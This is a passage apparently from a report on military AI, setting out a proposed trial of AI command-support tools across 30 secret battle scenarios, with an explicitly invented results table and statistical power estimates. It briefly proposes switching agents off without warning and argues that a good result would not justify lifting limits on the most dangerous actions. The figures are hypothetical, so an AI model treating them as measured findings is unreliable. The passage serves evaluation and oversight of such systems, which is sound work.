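1. People outside the programme write 30 situations and keep them secret. Together they call for all six of Alberts' components of agility, so some require a quick strike while others change the mission, damage the force or defeat every known method.
2. In ten of the situations, links fail or reports are false. In a few, the best response is to leave the plan alone, which would catch a tool that replans whenever anything moves.
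3. Before anyone plays, judges define an acceptable result and a deadline for each situation.
4. Eighteen headquarters each fight all 30 battles against a live opposing team, ten with each set of equipment. The organisers vary the order and the pairings so that six headquarters fight each situation with each set.
5. The organisers record the time from the change in circumstances until the response takes effect, and whether the result was acceptable.

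To help explain a defeat, judges could also score the eight criteria for effective command that Richard and colleagues list, including the quality of information, shared awareness and whether officers trust the software as much as it deserves. In a separate exercise lasting several days, the organisers could let the agents build up memories, as they would in service, and then switch the agents off without warning.

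If each battle took four hours, every headquarters would need 15 eight-hour days. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Existing tools | Clean data | Clean data and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time to respond | 90 minutes | 70 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Acceptable results, links working and reports true | 72 of 120 | 87 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Acceptable results, links cut or reports false | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
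| Acceptable results, all battles | 99 of 180 | 117 of 180 | 126 of 180 |

The headquarters with AI respond in half the time and get acceptable results in 70 per cent of battles, against 55 per cent for those with existing tools. Response times alone would not show a buyer that clean data alone account for ten of those 15 percentage points, or that the AI seems to do harm when links fail or reports are false, which is when an A2/AD war would test it most.

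Even this trial would leave some doubt. About 160 independent battles for each set of equipment are enough to detect a difference of 15 points. The five-point difference between clean data and AI could easily be chance, and detecting one that small would take nearly 1,400 battles per set. Each figure in the row for cut links and false reports comes from 60 battles, which are too few to prove that AI does harm there, so the organisers should repeat that part first.

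The trial would provide even less evidence about disasters. If none occurred in the 180 battles with AI, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent per battle. A good result would therefore not justify removing the rules that stop the software from taking the most dangerous actions.
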